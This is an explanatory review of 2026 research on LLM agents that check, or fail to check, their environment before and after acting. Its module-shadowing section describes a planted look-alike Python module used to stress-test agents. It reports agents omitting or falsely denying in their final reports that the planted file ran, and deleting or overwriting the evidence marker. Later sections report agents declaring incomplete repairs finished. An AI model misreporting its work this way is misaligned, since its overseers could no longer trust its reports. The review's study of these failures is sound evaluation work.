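The prompt in this experiment included the fact that the function had changed, which agents have to discover for themselves. An agent working on a project may have no reason to look up a function it believes it knows. If the developers have removed the function, the program will stop with an error when it tries to call it. A deprecated function usually still works, so running the program produces at most a warning. The models in this study also had training data from before December 2023, and newer ones may handle such changes better.

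### Module shadowing

An import can make a program's outcome depend on a file that the agent never meant to use. When a Python program contains the line "import xml", Python searches a list of folders in order and normally loads the first module it finds with that name. The folder the program runs from often comes first. If that folder contains a file named xml.py, Python loads it instead of the standard library's xml module and runs the code in it.

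This kind of shadowing can leave an edit with no effect if the agent changes one copy of a module while the program loads the other. It can also make the program run a file that appears unrelated to the task. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. They planted a Python file with the same name as a standard module in a folder, then asked agents to process some data there. The planted file passed on everything from the real module, so the agent's program worked normally. It also wrote a small marker file, a harmless stand-in for what an attacker's code might do.

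The researchers ran each of 15 models three times in each of two conditions, for a total of 90 trials. In the direct condition, the planted file had the name of a module that programs for this task commonly import directly. In the indirect condition, it had the name of a module that other libraries import, so it could run even if the agent's program never mentioned it. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

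| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the planted file before it ran | 40 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| Agent explicitly recognized the shadowing in time or as the file first ran | 22 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Planted file ran | 23 of 45 (51%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |

An agent that reads the planted file can learn what its code does, but not when Python will run it. That depends on the order in which Python searches the folders and, in the indirect condition, on what other libraries import. The file later ran in 59 of the 80 trials in which the agent had read it.

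Recognizing the shadowing helped more but didn't always prevent the file from running. The file ran in 10 of the 29 trials where the agent had explicitly recognized the shadowing, compared with 52 of the other 61. In three of those 10 trials, the agent first ran the file as a deliberate test. One agent, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, isolated Python from the folder, then imported the planted module to test its suspicion. In another trial, an agent using Qwen3.8-Max stated that it should not run the file, then used a library that imported it.

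Agents had a safer probe available, since Python can report which file it would load for a given name without running that file. They could also have avoided the danger by starting Python from another folder or with an option that excludes the current one. These precautions have to cover every run. In 25 trials the agent isolated only some of its runs, and the planted file ran in 22 of those trials.

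GPT-6 Astra was the only model that never ran the planted file. In all six trials, it started Python from outside the folder but didn't mention the risk. It may have recognized the risk in reasoning that the researchers couldn't see, or it may have started Python that way out of habit.

Six trials per model are too few to rank the models reliably. The agents also chose their own precautions, so part of the apparent benefit of recognizing the problem may arise because more careful models both notice it and work more safely. The setting was also artificial. The agents had no network access and few installed libraries, and some suspected a test. Accidental shadowing is easier to notice, because a file that shares a module's name by chance usually lacks functions the program needs and causes an error.

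The agents' final reports were unreliable. The planted file ran in 62 trials, and the agent didn't mention the problem in 49 of its reports on them. The agents had explicitly recognized the shadowing at some point in 28 of the 62 trials, so ignorance explains only some of the omissions. Some agents may have thought a harmless marker wasn't worth reporting. But in three trials the agent wrongly reported that the file had not run, including a GLM-5.3 trial in which the monitor recorded 19 runs.

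An owner also could not rely on inspecting the folder afterward. The agent deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwrote it in four others. In another trial, the planted file never ran, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been, so Yang and colleagues needed the monitor's records to establish that nothing had gone wrong.

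## Experiments on services and tools: do agents check before acting and notice when nothing changed?

A coding agent can usually rerun a program's tests soon after an edit, but a change to a running service may take minutes to show an effect, and other things can go wrong in the meantime. To study how agents handle this, researchers deliberately break part of a working system (fault injection) and ask an agent to repair it. Other experiments use simulated tools, such as a refund system, so that researchers can record exactly what an agent found out before it acted.

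### Repairs after a right or wrong diagnosis

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 repair problems on Kubernetes, a system that runs the parts of an application across a group of computers. The agent submits a diagnosis, then repairs the service. A language model grades the diagnosis with a nine-question checklist, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the service has recovered. The agent never learns whether its diagnosis was right.

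The researchers tested Stratus, an agent designed for this work, and two general coding agents. The table gives the share of runs in which the repair worked.

| | After a right diagnosis | After a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% |

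The gap probably overstates how much a correct diagnosis helps, since simple faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Repairs can also succeed after a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes a familiar remedy for the symptom works even though the agent has misunderstood the cause. In other runs, the first repair does nothing, and the agent sees that the fault is still there and tries a different explanation.

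A failed repair is a null result, and agents differed in how they responded to one. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 averaged 1.9 after a wrong diagnosis and 1.8 after a right one, so it hardly changed its behavior when the fault persisted.

Sonnet's extra attempts also disappeared when the researchers added noise (brief, unrelated disturbances). It then made about 1.6 attempts whether its diagnosis was right or wrong, and its success after a wrong diagnosis fell from 62% to 44%. It often ran out of time, so it may have noticed the fault but had no chance to act. Clark and colleagues counted attempts only for Stratus, which is built to undo a repair and try again. Other agents might respond less well to a failed repair.

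### Looking in the wrong place

On average, the agents ran between 19 and 28 read-only commands before their first change, but they tended to settle on the first plausible problem they found. In one case, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus instead raised the memory limit of another component, which could not fix the fault.

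Agents also stuck to an explanation after finding evidence against it. In another problem, the researchers changed a database password. The agents could see that a component reached the database but failed to log in, which suggests a wrong password. Yet they often blamed a memory shortage. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still blamed a memory shortage.

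One agent tried to repair a network rule that did not exist. The researchers had changed a setting so that every service kept stopping to free up memory. The agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, although the second service did its work in microseconds. It concluded that a network rule was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction and proposed repairs to that rule. It never looked at the memory setting. If the agent had access to the network rules, listing them would have shown that it was wrong.

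That fault was also of a type that can outlast its cause. For example, a brief overload makes requests time out, the programs that sent them retry, and the retries keep the service overloaded. Correcting the setting that started the problem may then have no visible effect until somebody also restarts the services or removes a limit on their capacity. An agent that tries these changes one at a time may wrongly reject each of them, as with blickets that work only together. Agents sometimes succeeded by correcting the setting and restarting the services, but none identified both the setting and the capacity limit that together caused the failure.

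### Ineffective changes when time is short

In *SREGym*, a fault stays in place until the agent deals with it or runs out of time. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) added time pressure in *SRE-Marathon* by injecting about sixty faults over an hour, with about six active at once. The researchers' software removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. The agent started a new round of work every two minutes, with access to all the alerts raised so far.

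In one run, a service in an online shop had the wrong value in the setting that selects which version of the program to run. The right repair was to roll the service back to its previous version. Claude Code identified the faulty service, then made two configuration changes that had no effect and proposed a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the rollback at minute 52. The researchers' software removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect, so the repair didn't count.

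In a different application with the same kind of fault, another agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered within five more minutes. The comparison involves only two runs, but it illustrates how ineffective changes can prevent a recovery. Claude Code had found the right service but missed its chance to fix it because it changed the wrong settings.

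A simple agent called ReAct made 46 changes across its three runs with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them were aimed at faults that it never repaired. For two other agents, nearly half of the changes were to services that had no active fault, where a change can't repair a fault but can cause one. These counts don't measure whether each change had an effect.

The best of the ten methods, a fixed table of rules with no language model, repaired 2.4% of the faults in time. Under a lighter load of five faults, which were left in place until the end of the run, ReAct repaired half. With ten faults, it repaired 18%, and the most common outcome was a change that failed to fix the fault. The short runs differed from the long ones in several other ways, so Tian and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to workload. They also used inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

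The researchers compared each run with one in which no agent took part. With Kimi K2.5, four of the methods left users with roughly a quarter to a half more failed or slow requests than doing nothing. Much of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs rather than harm from mistaken changes, because one of the four methods made only five changes in three runs. With the other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, all four did better than doing nothing.

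### An "approved" server with a stale record

Agents can also stop too soon because they check something that only appears to show success. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task based on a real incident at a university computing center that shares data with other sites. After a rebuild, one of the center's servers had a new identity that didn't match its record in a central registry, which blocked requests for data.

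Some agents saw that the server's status was "approved" and didn't check the cryptographic key that the status was supposed to confirm. The stale record stayed in the registry, and the fault remained. An approval may have been accurate when somebody gave it, but it is poor evidence about a server that has since changed. In this task, an agent could have compared the key in the registry with the one on the server and then requested some data.

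Other agents corrected the record but made a second server unreachable. Most of the strongest attempts fully restored the service but left a marker showing the incident as open. Only one of 54 attempts both restored the service and closed the incident. The marker didn't affect clients' access to data, but it could lead the center's staff to look for a problem that no longer existed.

Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 12 tasks. The agents passed 92% of the checks on whether the system worked right away and 81% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart. They passed 39% of the checks for leftovers, such as the incident marker, but all of these checks came from two tasks.

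In *InfraBench*, some agents made the opposite mistake from the one in the OpenSSH example, where the agent saved a setting that the running program did not use. These agents changed the running system without saving the new setting, so the repair worked only until the next restart. An agent would need to check both the running service and the saved file to catch both mistakes.

Hidden settings were another common problem. Fifteen of the 18 combinations left a harmful entry in a configuration database in at least one attempt. On one storage system, agents repaired the settings they could easily see, but a separate limit on individual devices kept slowing the system's recovery.

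Agents can do damage just by investigating. One task required agents to recover data from a SQLite database whose latest changes were in a separate log file. Opening the database before copying that file, even just to look inside, could make SQLite clear the log and erase the data the agent needed. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. Copying both files first would have made it safe to open the database.

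### Declaring success too early

Newer models still have trouble telling whether a repair has worked. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 runs of ten models on 20 tasks in three applications. After the agent finished, the researchers' software measured the service under fresh traffic for three minutes. It also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 59%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54%.

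Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. In 595 runs on these tasks, the agent made only some of the necessary changes, and in 549 of those it reported that the repair was complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. An agent that sees one symptom disappear may assume it has found the only cause.

Agents made every necessary change in 1,638 runs, but passed 59% of those. About half of the failures occurred because the service had not recovered when the agent declared success. Sometimes it needed more time to work through a backlog. More often, the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records that the agent also needed to clean up. In most of the other failures, the agent made the right change and then spoiled it, for example by moving a maintenance job to another unsafe time.

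In these runs, agents that checked more did not succeed more often. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct change passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% of those that took ten minutes or longer. The slower runs probably include more difficult situations, because an agent that sees a remaining problem has reason to keep working, so this difference doesn't show that checking is harmful. Raising reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest increased the pass rate only from 39% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than doubled the cost.

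A brief test can also pass just before a fault returns. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested the database in the fraction of a second before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, all 17 reports of success were correct.

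The researchers built this altered task to test their own checks and do not treat it as a measure of the agents. But similar conditions occur on ordinary servers, where a management program may periodically restore the settings it is configured to maintain. If an agent edits one of these settings, the change will work until the program reverses it. To detect the reversal, the agent has to test again after the program has had time to run.

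### Evidence before an action

The experiments on running services mostly grade agents on the result, but an agent can get a good result by luck, for example by refunding the right charge without checking that the customer was owed a refund. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines what agents had established before they acted. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six areas, including customer service, healthcare and the operation of computer systems.

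Suppose an agent has to refund charge C2 because it duplicates charge C1. Before issuing the refund, the agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and how much the customer paid. The benchmark keeps a ledger of every fact the agent learns, with its source and the item it describes. If the agent reads that C1 was for $49.99, this does not count as evidence about C2, even if the two amounts are the same. If a later message to the customer must include a refund number, it must be the one this refund returned.

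SafeActBench mostly tests whether an action is justified rather than whether it would have an effect, so its results are evidence about a habit closely related to checking that an intervention point is live.

The study tested five models, each with two harnesses. In 131 cases, the agent had to gather evidence and then take one action. In 37% to 67% of the runs where it attempted an action, depending on the model and harness, the agent acted before it had all the evidence. When agents waited for all the evidence, nine of the ten model-harness combinations completed the task correctly at least 93% of the time, and the tenth did so 83% of the time.

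Some of the early actions were right, because the benchmark counts any action as early if the agent takes it before gathering the required facts, which are on a list agents can't see. Agents may also find it easier to complete the evidence in simple cases, which would make their later actions look more reliable. Even so, these figures suggest that agents have more trouble deciding when they know enough than carrying out an action.

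In another part of the benchmark, the agent receives the facts and must decide whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. GLM-5.2 with the ZCode harness made 98% of these decisions correctly but succeeded in only 32% of the cases where it had to investigate and act. The gap remained when Lin and colleagues used the same cases for both tests. Three combinations of model and harness judged at least 95% of the actions correctly but completed at most 52% of the tasks. A model may therefore correctly identify that an action needs certain evidence and still fail to gather it.

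Agents also made the opposite error. In the 175 cases where the right response was to investigate fully and then do nothing, agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs. The harness affected which error was more common. With ZCode, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of the single-action cases and failed to act in 1%. With the other harness, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%, so its overall failure rate was nearly the same. In FixedBench, too, prompts that reduced needless edits made agents overlook more of the remaining bugs.

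### When a decisive record is missing

To test how much agents rely on the evidence they retrieve, the researchers took 43 of the single-action cases, made one decisive record unavailable in each, and ran three combinations of model and harness. The agents acted less often than when the record was available, but they still acted in about half of the runs.

In 65 of the 66 runs in which the agents acted, they also called the tool that would normally return the missing record. The analysis does not show whether they called it before acting, so they may not have known the record was missing when they acted. But in nearly all of these runs, the agent knew where to look. Agents held back more often when a record contradicted the action than when a record was missing, although the researchers tested contradictions in only 22 cases.

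The researchers then tried two changes while keeping the record unavailable. In one, they presented the relevant tool results directly to the agent. In the other, the requester claimed that somebody had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. The table shows in how many of the 43 cases the agent still acted.

| | Record missing | Tool results presented | Requester vouches for the record |
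|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8 | 23 | 13 | 6 |

The requester's claim made all three agents more cautious, even though it might seem reassuring. It may have drawn their attention to a record they couldn't find. A general warning that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe made no clear difference. If pointing to the particular gap helped, a harness might do better to show an agent which fact is missing than to tell it to be careful. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, and with 43 cases it could have missed a modest effect of the warning.

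Adding irrelevant records made the agents look up more information but had no clear effect on how often they acted. The number of checks an agent runs is therefore a poor measure of whether it uses the results.

### When the reply leaves the result unclear

After acting, an agent has to find out whether the action worked. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reply leaves this unclear. In 12 tasks, the agent must take an action such as booking a train, issuing a refund or submitting a code change. Its first attempt returns a status such as "pending" and a message that the result is not yet confirmed.

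The researchers run each task in two versions. In one, the action has taken effect, and in the other it has not. The reply is identical, so the agent can't tell from it which version it is in. Two simple responses each fail in one version:

| Agent's response | If the action took effect | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action without checking | Duplicate booking or refund | Correct result |
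| Assume that it worked | Correct result | Nothing happened |
| Check, and repeat only if necessary | Correct result | Correct result |

In every task, the agent can check the result of its action, for example by listing the traveler's bookings or reading the refunds on an order. This check tests a postcondition and gives the agent information that the reply omits.

The researchers ran 15 openly available models once on each task in each version, for 180 runs per version. With ordinary replies, the models completed the task in 70 of 180 runs. With the ambiguous reply, they completed it in 67 runs when the action had taken effect but only 14 when it had not. One would expect this pattern if most agents treated the ambiguous reply as a success, since doing so made little difference when they were right and nearly always led to failure when they were wrong.

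The agents' next actions support this explanation. In 235 of the 310 runs where agents received the ambiguous reply, they neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried the action. Some may have given up rather than assumed success. The researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data, so it is less reliable than a planned test.

With ordinary replies, three of the 15 models Zhu and colleagues tested completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks, while the best two completed 22. A model that can't complete a booking under normal conditions will also fail when the reply is unclear, however it interprets the result, so the combined figures are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

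An earlier benchmark, *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), included a simpler test of whether an agent notices that its last action changed nothing. An agent that misses this may continue with a plan that depends on the change. The ambiguous replies are harder to handle because the agent has to look for the result instead of just noticing it.

### Misleading environments

The agents discussed so far had at least one reliable place to check. But an environment can also contain false or outdated information, placed there accidentally or deliberately. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) found that agents lost half of their step budgets in false structures. Such an agent may run many probes and get a plausible result from each without learning anything about the outcome it is trying to change.

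*EnvTrustBench* (2026) tests whether agents trust their observations too readily. Lin and colleagues describe it as giving agents potentially misleading observations and testing whether they check them against current evidence before following a wrong path. The "approved" status in *InfraBench* accidentally created the same problem.

Information can also go out of date during a task. In another part of *AGIBenchmark*, the agent starts with an old version of one fact, such as a price or a rule. The first time it uses the information, it gets a notice that explains what has changed. Each of the 15 models attempted the 24 tasks with and without such a correction. In 52 of the 360 comparisons, the model succeeded without a correction and failed with one, while the reverse happened in 20. Each version ran only once, so some of these differences are chance. But the imbalance suggests that agents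 sometimes fail to revise their work even when notified of a change, and a real server may not notify them.

### What simulated tools and running services can show

Simulated tools give researchers control that would be hard to get on a real server. Researchers can make a tool return identical replies in two situations that differ in one hidden fact, or remove a single record and leave everything else unchanged. They can then tell what an agent knew when it acted and whether a missing fact changed its decision. But in *AGIBenchmark*, for example, events happen only in response to the agent's own calls, so the agent never has to decide how long to wait for an effect or whether someone else caused it.

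Running services add delays, restarts, other faults and continuing traffic. They also let an agent make a change and see how the system responds, which recorded logs don't allow. Clark and colleagues argue that benchmarks built on these logs leave out much of the skill they should measure, including the ability to run probes. In *Incident-Arena*, many failures appeared only when traffic continued after the repair or when the service restarted.

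A benchmark needs realistic faults as well as a running service. Some benchmarks use a tool that continually slows the network or stops programs, so the only real repair is to turn off the tool. Others count a problem as solved when an alert disappears. In ITBench, an earlier benchmark, an agent can pass 8 of 18 repair tasks with a loop that keeps restarting programs, without finding the cause. Its score would therefore be weak evidence that it can identify a live intervention point.

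Researchers also have to check their own interventions, and they need the same precautions as an agent making a repair. When Tian and colleagues inject a fault by changing a program, they confirm that text from the change appears in the new version and in no earlier one, because an error message alone would not prove that the changed version was running. When they change a setting, they check the value in use and repeat the test after restoring the original value.

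Tests on running services are harder to repeat, and their results vary more. In *SRE-Marathon*, the same agent with the same model scored between 7 and 20 out of 100 on one application, depending on which faults the schedule included. The test applications are also small. The largest in *SREGym* has 40 services, while large companies run thousands, so an agent at such a company would have many more plausible places to make an ineffective change.

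Few of these experiments include people, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the agents and how much to the difficulty of the work. DBA-Bench, a set of database repair problems that Fu and colleagues discuss, is an exception. Human database administrators safely repaired 93% of its problems, compared with 18% for the best automated system in that study.

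## Trials of methods that make agents probe before acting

Agents in the experiments on code and services often failed to run a suitable probe they had, or ran it and acted against the result. Several research groups have built methods that make checks a fixed step in an agent's work, instead of leaving the agent to decide whether to check.

### EnvProbe: choosing which belief to check

An agent that works on a task for a long time builds up beliefs about its environment, and some of them go out of date. Checking every belief before every action would leave little time for the task. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, present EnvProbe, a procedure for choosing which belief to check and when. The agent stores its beliefs as a list of fields, such as whether a tool is available, and repeats these steps:

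1. The agent proposes its next action.
2. EnvProbe gives each field four scores between 0 and 1. They measure how important the field is to the task, how closely the proposed action depends on it, how long ago the agent last checked it, and how unsure the agent says it is.
3. EnvProbe adds the four scores and picks the field with the highest total.
4. If the total reaches a fixed threshold and the agent has probes left in its budget, the agent probes that field and learns its true value. Otherwise, it carries out the proposed action.
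5. After a probe, the agent corrects the belief and plans again.

In an invented example, an agent is about to edit the main OpenSSH settings file and is 90% sure that no other file overrides it. That belief might score 1 for importance, 1 for dependency, 1 for age because the agent has never checked it, and 0.1 for uncertainty, a total of 3.1. A belief about the server's welcome message might score 0.1, 0, 1 and 0.5 on the same measures, a total of 1.6. With a threshold of 2.5, the agent would check for an override but would not check the welcome message, even though it is less sure about the message.

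Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in three simulated environments whose facts changed during the task. Separately from task success, they measured world-state accuracy, the share of the agent's beliefs that were correct at the end. Most of the beliefs were still wrong. In the environment with interdependent tools, accuracy was 43.1% with EnvProbe and 31.3% for an agent that probed at regular intervals. In the other two environments, which involved routes and object locations, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

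Task success in the tool environment was 20.5%. When Song and Cai removed the uncertainty score, accuracy rose to 48.8% but task success fell to 8.2%. The agent's confidence was thus a poor guide to which beliefs were wrong, although using it helped the agent finish more tasks. Song and Cai relate this result to the steps that probing takes away from the task. They also point out that an agent that probes only what it doubts will never discover errors in beliefs it is confident about.

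The scores for importance and dependency mattered most. EnvProbe's accuracy fell to 27.1% without the importance score and to 31.0% without the dependency score, in both cases no better than probing at regular intervals.

Two of the results are hard to explain. In one comparison in the route and object environments, an agent that never probed was more accurate (38.7%) than EnvProbe. In the tool environment, where EnvProbe had its largest advantage, Song and Cai counted no probes that corrected a wrong belief. They attribute the zero count to a limitation in how their scoring handles that environment, but the source of the advantage remains unclear.

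The simulations also made probing easier than it would be on a real server, because every probe returned accurate information and changed nothing. EnvProbe also needs a ready-made list of fields, with their importance and the connections between them, so an agent that had never thought of an overriding file would have no field for it to score.

### ACCORD: seeking support for an action

Other methods start from a proposed action and check the facts relevant to it. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests such a method mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark of nine simulated everyday apps, including email, a phone and a shop. The agent carries out a fictional user's requests by calling the apps' functions.

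The work on ACCORD began with a review of 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini. In 37% of them, the agent failed mainly because it acted without information it needed. For example, an agent asked to delete a payment card from every app deleted it from one and assumed that no other app stored it. In another 33%, the agent already had the information but acted against it. More probing would not have helped in those runs, so ACCORD also reminds the agent of earlier results.

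Whenever the agent proposes a write, an action that changes the environment, ACCORD pauses the write and has a second model review it. The reviewer rereads the record of the task and runs read-only probes to fill any gaps. It checks that the write meets the conditions in the user's request and refers to the right items, then approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the agent receives the evidence and tries again.

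ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on AppWorld's harder "challenge" tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. The timing of the checks seems to matter. On the ordinary tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 63.7% without help and 78.0% with ACCORD. When it was instead prompted to explore the apps before starting, it succeeded in 61.9%, only three fewer tasks than without help. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent exploring in advance doesn't yet know which facts it will need later, and may lose track of those it finds.

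Asking the model to criticize each proposed write without probing lowered its success rate to 60.1%. It often made false assumptions about the apps and rejected correct actions because of them.

### BlackSwan: seeking evidence against an action

A wrong action can pass every check that looks only for support, as the models in the number game showed when they tested only examples that fit their guesses. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, therefore built a method that looks for evidence against each write. They call it BlackSwan, because a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. It has four steps:

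1. The agent predicts what the write will accomplish.
2. It lists up to five specific ways in which the write could be wrong. It must finish the list before gathering any new evidence.
3. It tests each suspicion against earlier results or with read-only probes, and marks it as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. "Deferred" means that no available read can settle it.
4. If the agent has confirmed any suspicion, the harness withholds the write and the agent drafts another, which goes through the same steps. Otherwise, the write goes ahead.

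The agent can redraft a write up to three times. The harness then runs the last version, even if a suspicion remains. When the agent is about to declare the task finished, it must instead list the parts that might be unfinished.

In one AppWorld task, a user wants to turn off the alarms for meetings that coworkers have canceled by email. An agent using ACCORD and another using BlackSwan both searched for "cancel meeting" and found two emails. The ACCORD agent turned off the two matching alarms. Its reviewer then searched for "cancel", found no other canceled meetings and approved the result. The BlackSwan agent proposed turning off the same two alarms, but then suspected that somebody had worded a cancellation differently. It searched for phrases such as "cannot make", found a third email, titled "Skip this time?", and turned off all three alarms.

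The table shows the share of the 417 challenge tasks that each method completed with Qwen3.5-27B. ReAct is the agent without added checks, and ACE gives the agent a set of lessons learned from training tasks.

| | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, as rerun by Oh and colleagues | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| ACCORD, as originally published | 69.8% | – |
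| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% |

BlackSwan beat the best rival by 14.9 percentage points with extended reasoning and by 25.2 without it. These gaps probably overstate its advantage over ACCORD. Oh and colleagues wrote their own version of ACCORD because its code was unreleased, and they gave each agent one worked example. Given three examples, ACCORD reached 71.9% with extended reasoning and 69.3% without it, which would reduce BlackSwan's lead to about 12 or 13 points in both cases.

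BlackSwan also improved on ReAct with three other models, including GLM-5.3-Flash, whose score rose from 77.5% to 83.5%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised Qwen's success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

To find out what made the difference, Oh and colleagues varied two parts of the method in runs without extended reasoning. The agent looked for evidence either for or against the write, and it either wrote down its checks in advance or chose them as it went along.

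| | Checks written in advance | Checks chosen along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for evidence against the write | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Looks for evidence in favor | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for counterevidence helped only when the agent committed to its suspicions first, possibly because an agent that chooses its checks as it goes tends to raise concerns it can easily dismiss.

ACCORD and BlackSwan also handle doubt differently. ACCORD instructs its reviewer to approve a write when it's unclear whether the write is correct. The reviewer rejected 8.4% of the writes it reviewed, compared with 54.4% for BlackSwan. On the action that ends a task, BlackSwan rejected 20.7% of attempts in tasks that failed and 2.9% in tasks that succeeded, so its rejections were a useful warning of failure. ACCORD rejected 1.8% of these attempts in tasks that failed and 4.1% in tasks that succeeded.

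These checks require extra calls to the model. BlackSwan makes at least two per write, and at least three if the agent identifies a possible problem. In one run, ACCORD reviewed about seven writes per task. Oh and colleagues measured total usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. With extended reasoning, a challenge task cost an average of 4.7 cents with ReAct, 13 cents with ACCORD and 44.7 cents with BlackSwan.

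### BlackSwan's procedure on the OpenSSH server

Suppose an agent using this procedure wants to set PasswordAuthentication to "no" in the main settings file and reload sshd. It predicts that the server will then refuse passwords for every account. Its list of suspicions might look like this on a server that otherwise follows Debian's defaults:

| Suspicion | Read-only test | Result |
|---|---|---|
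| The running server uses a different main file | Check the options that started it | Dismissed |
| Another file sets the same option first | Read the extra files | Confirmed |
| Keyboard-interactive login accepts passwords | Print the configuration with `sshd -T` | Dismissed |
| Somebody still depends on a password | Search the login records | Dismissed |
| The server will still accept passwords after the reload | None | Deferred |

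The second suspicion blocks the edit. The agent drafts a new one that also changes the extra file, and goes through the steps again.

Running `sshd -T` before the edit could not have revealed the override, because both files contained "yes" and it would have printed "yes" whichever file took precedence. The agent could edit a copy of the main file and run `sshd -T` on the copy, which would show the problem without affecting the server. But a harness that counted creating a file as a write would not allow this as a probe.

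The last suspicion is that the reload might fail, or that the agent might reload a different program from the one that answers connections. The agent can find out only through a trial action, in which it makes the edit, reloads the server and checks which login methods the server then offers.

BlackSwan lets an agent defer a suspicion and go ahead with a write, and does not require it to return to the suspicion afterward. But when the agent tries to declare the task finished, it must consider what may be unfinished. If it connects to the server at that point, it can discover that its edit had no effect.

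### Checks that use no language model

An ordinary program can catch some simple mistakes. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same action and environment. Before a command runs, one set of checks determines whether it is correctly formed, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts the options given.

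Althoubi tested the checks on 9,930 commands, four-fifths of them deliberately invalid. The checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm came from an option that the program accepts but the check had not found in the program's documentation. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option reduced false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more invalid commands. The first two checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Once the system had stored a program's options, a full check typically took less than three milliseconds.

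Another experiment tested whether 640 edits to Python files reached the right place. If an agent specifies an edit by line number and somebody then adds a line above it, the edit lands in the wrong place. Such edits silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time. When the agent named the function to replace, the edit replaced a different function of the same name 12.7% of the time, even though the file hadn't changed. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced either worked or failed with an error.

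Althoubi also built a tool that refuses an edit when it can't identify the location with enough certainty. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a looser method.

These checks test whether the agent can carry out an action as written, not whether the action will achieve its purpose. They can stop an agent from editing the wrong one of two functions with the same name, which may be a function that nothing calls. But the OpenSSH edit would pass, because the command is valid and changes the intended line. The invalid commands were also artificial, and the 42 commands and 9 edits by a Claude model that Althoubi tried were all valid, so the results don't show how many real mistakes the checks would prevent.

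### Checking the result afterward

A check after an action can test whether its postcondition is true. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested such a check for cases where a tool's reply leaves the result unclear, for example because the connection timed out. The harness waits briefly, then reads the state of the environment. The check has three possible answers:

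- True means that the action worked, so the harness doesn't repeat it.
- False means that it didn't work, so the harness tries again.
- Unknown means that the evidence doesn't settle the question, so the harness waits and checks again if it has attempts left.

The third answer matters because a change may take time to appear. If the harness treated every null result as false, it could repeat an action that had already worked. Each repeated request also carries the same identifier as the original, so a service that supports this can recognize and ignore duplicates.

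The trial used Gemini Flash-Lite and two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the check raised success on this task from 64% to 100% and reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. On the other task, recording an invoice, success was already 96% without the check, but the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 76% to 20%.

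The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the other agent was told to retry without checking. In a separate test, agents that retried without checking succeeded about 58% of the time. Those that checked and then retried if necessary succeeded about 72% of the time, and those that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time. The last two figures may differ only by chance, but they suggest most of the benefit came from checking.

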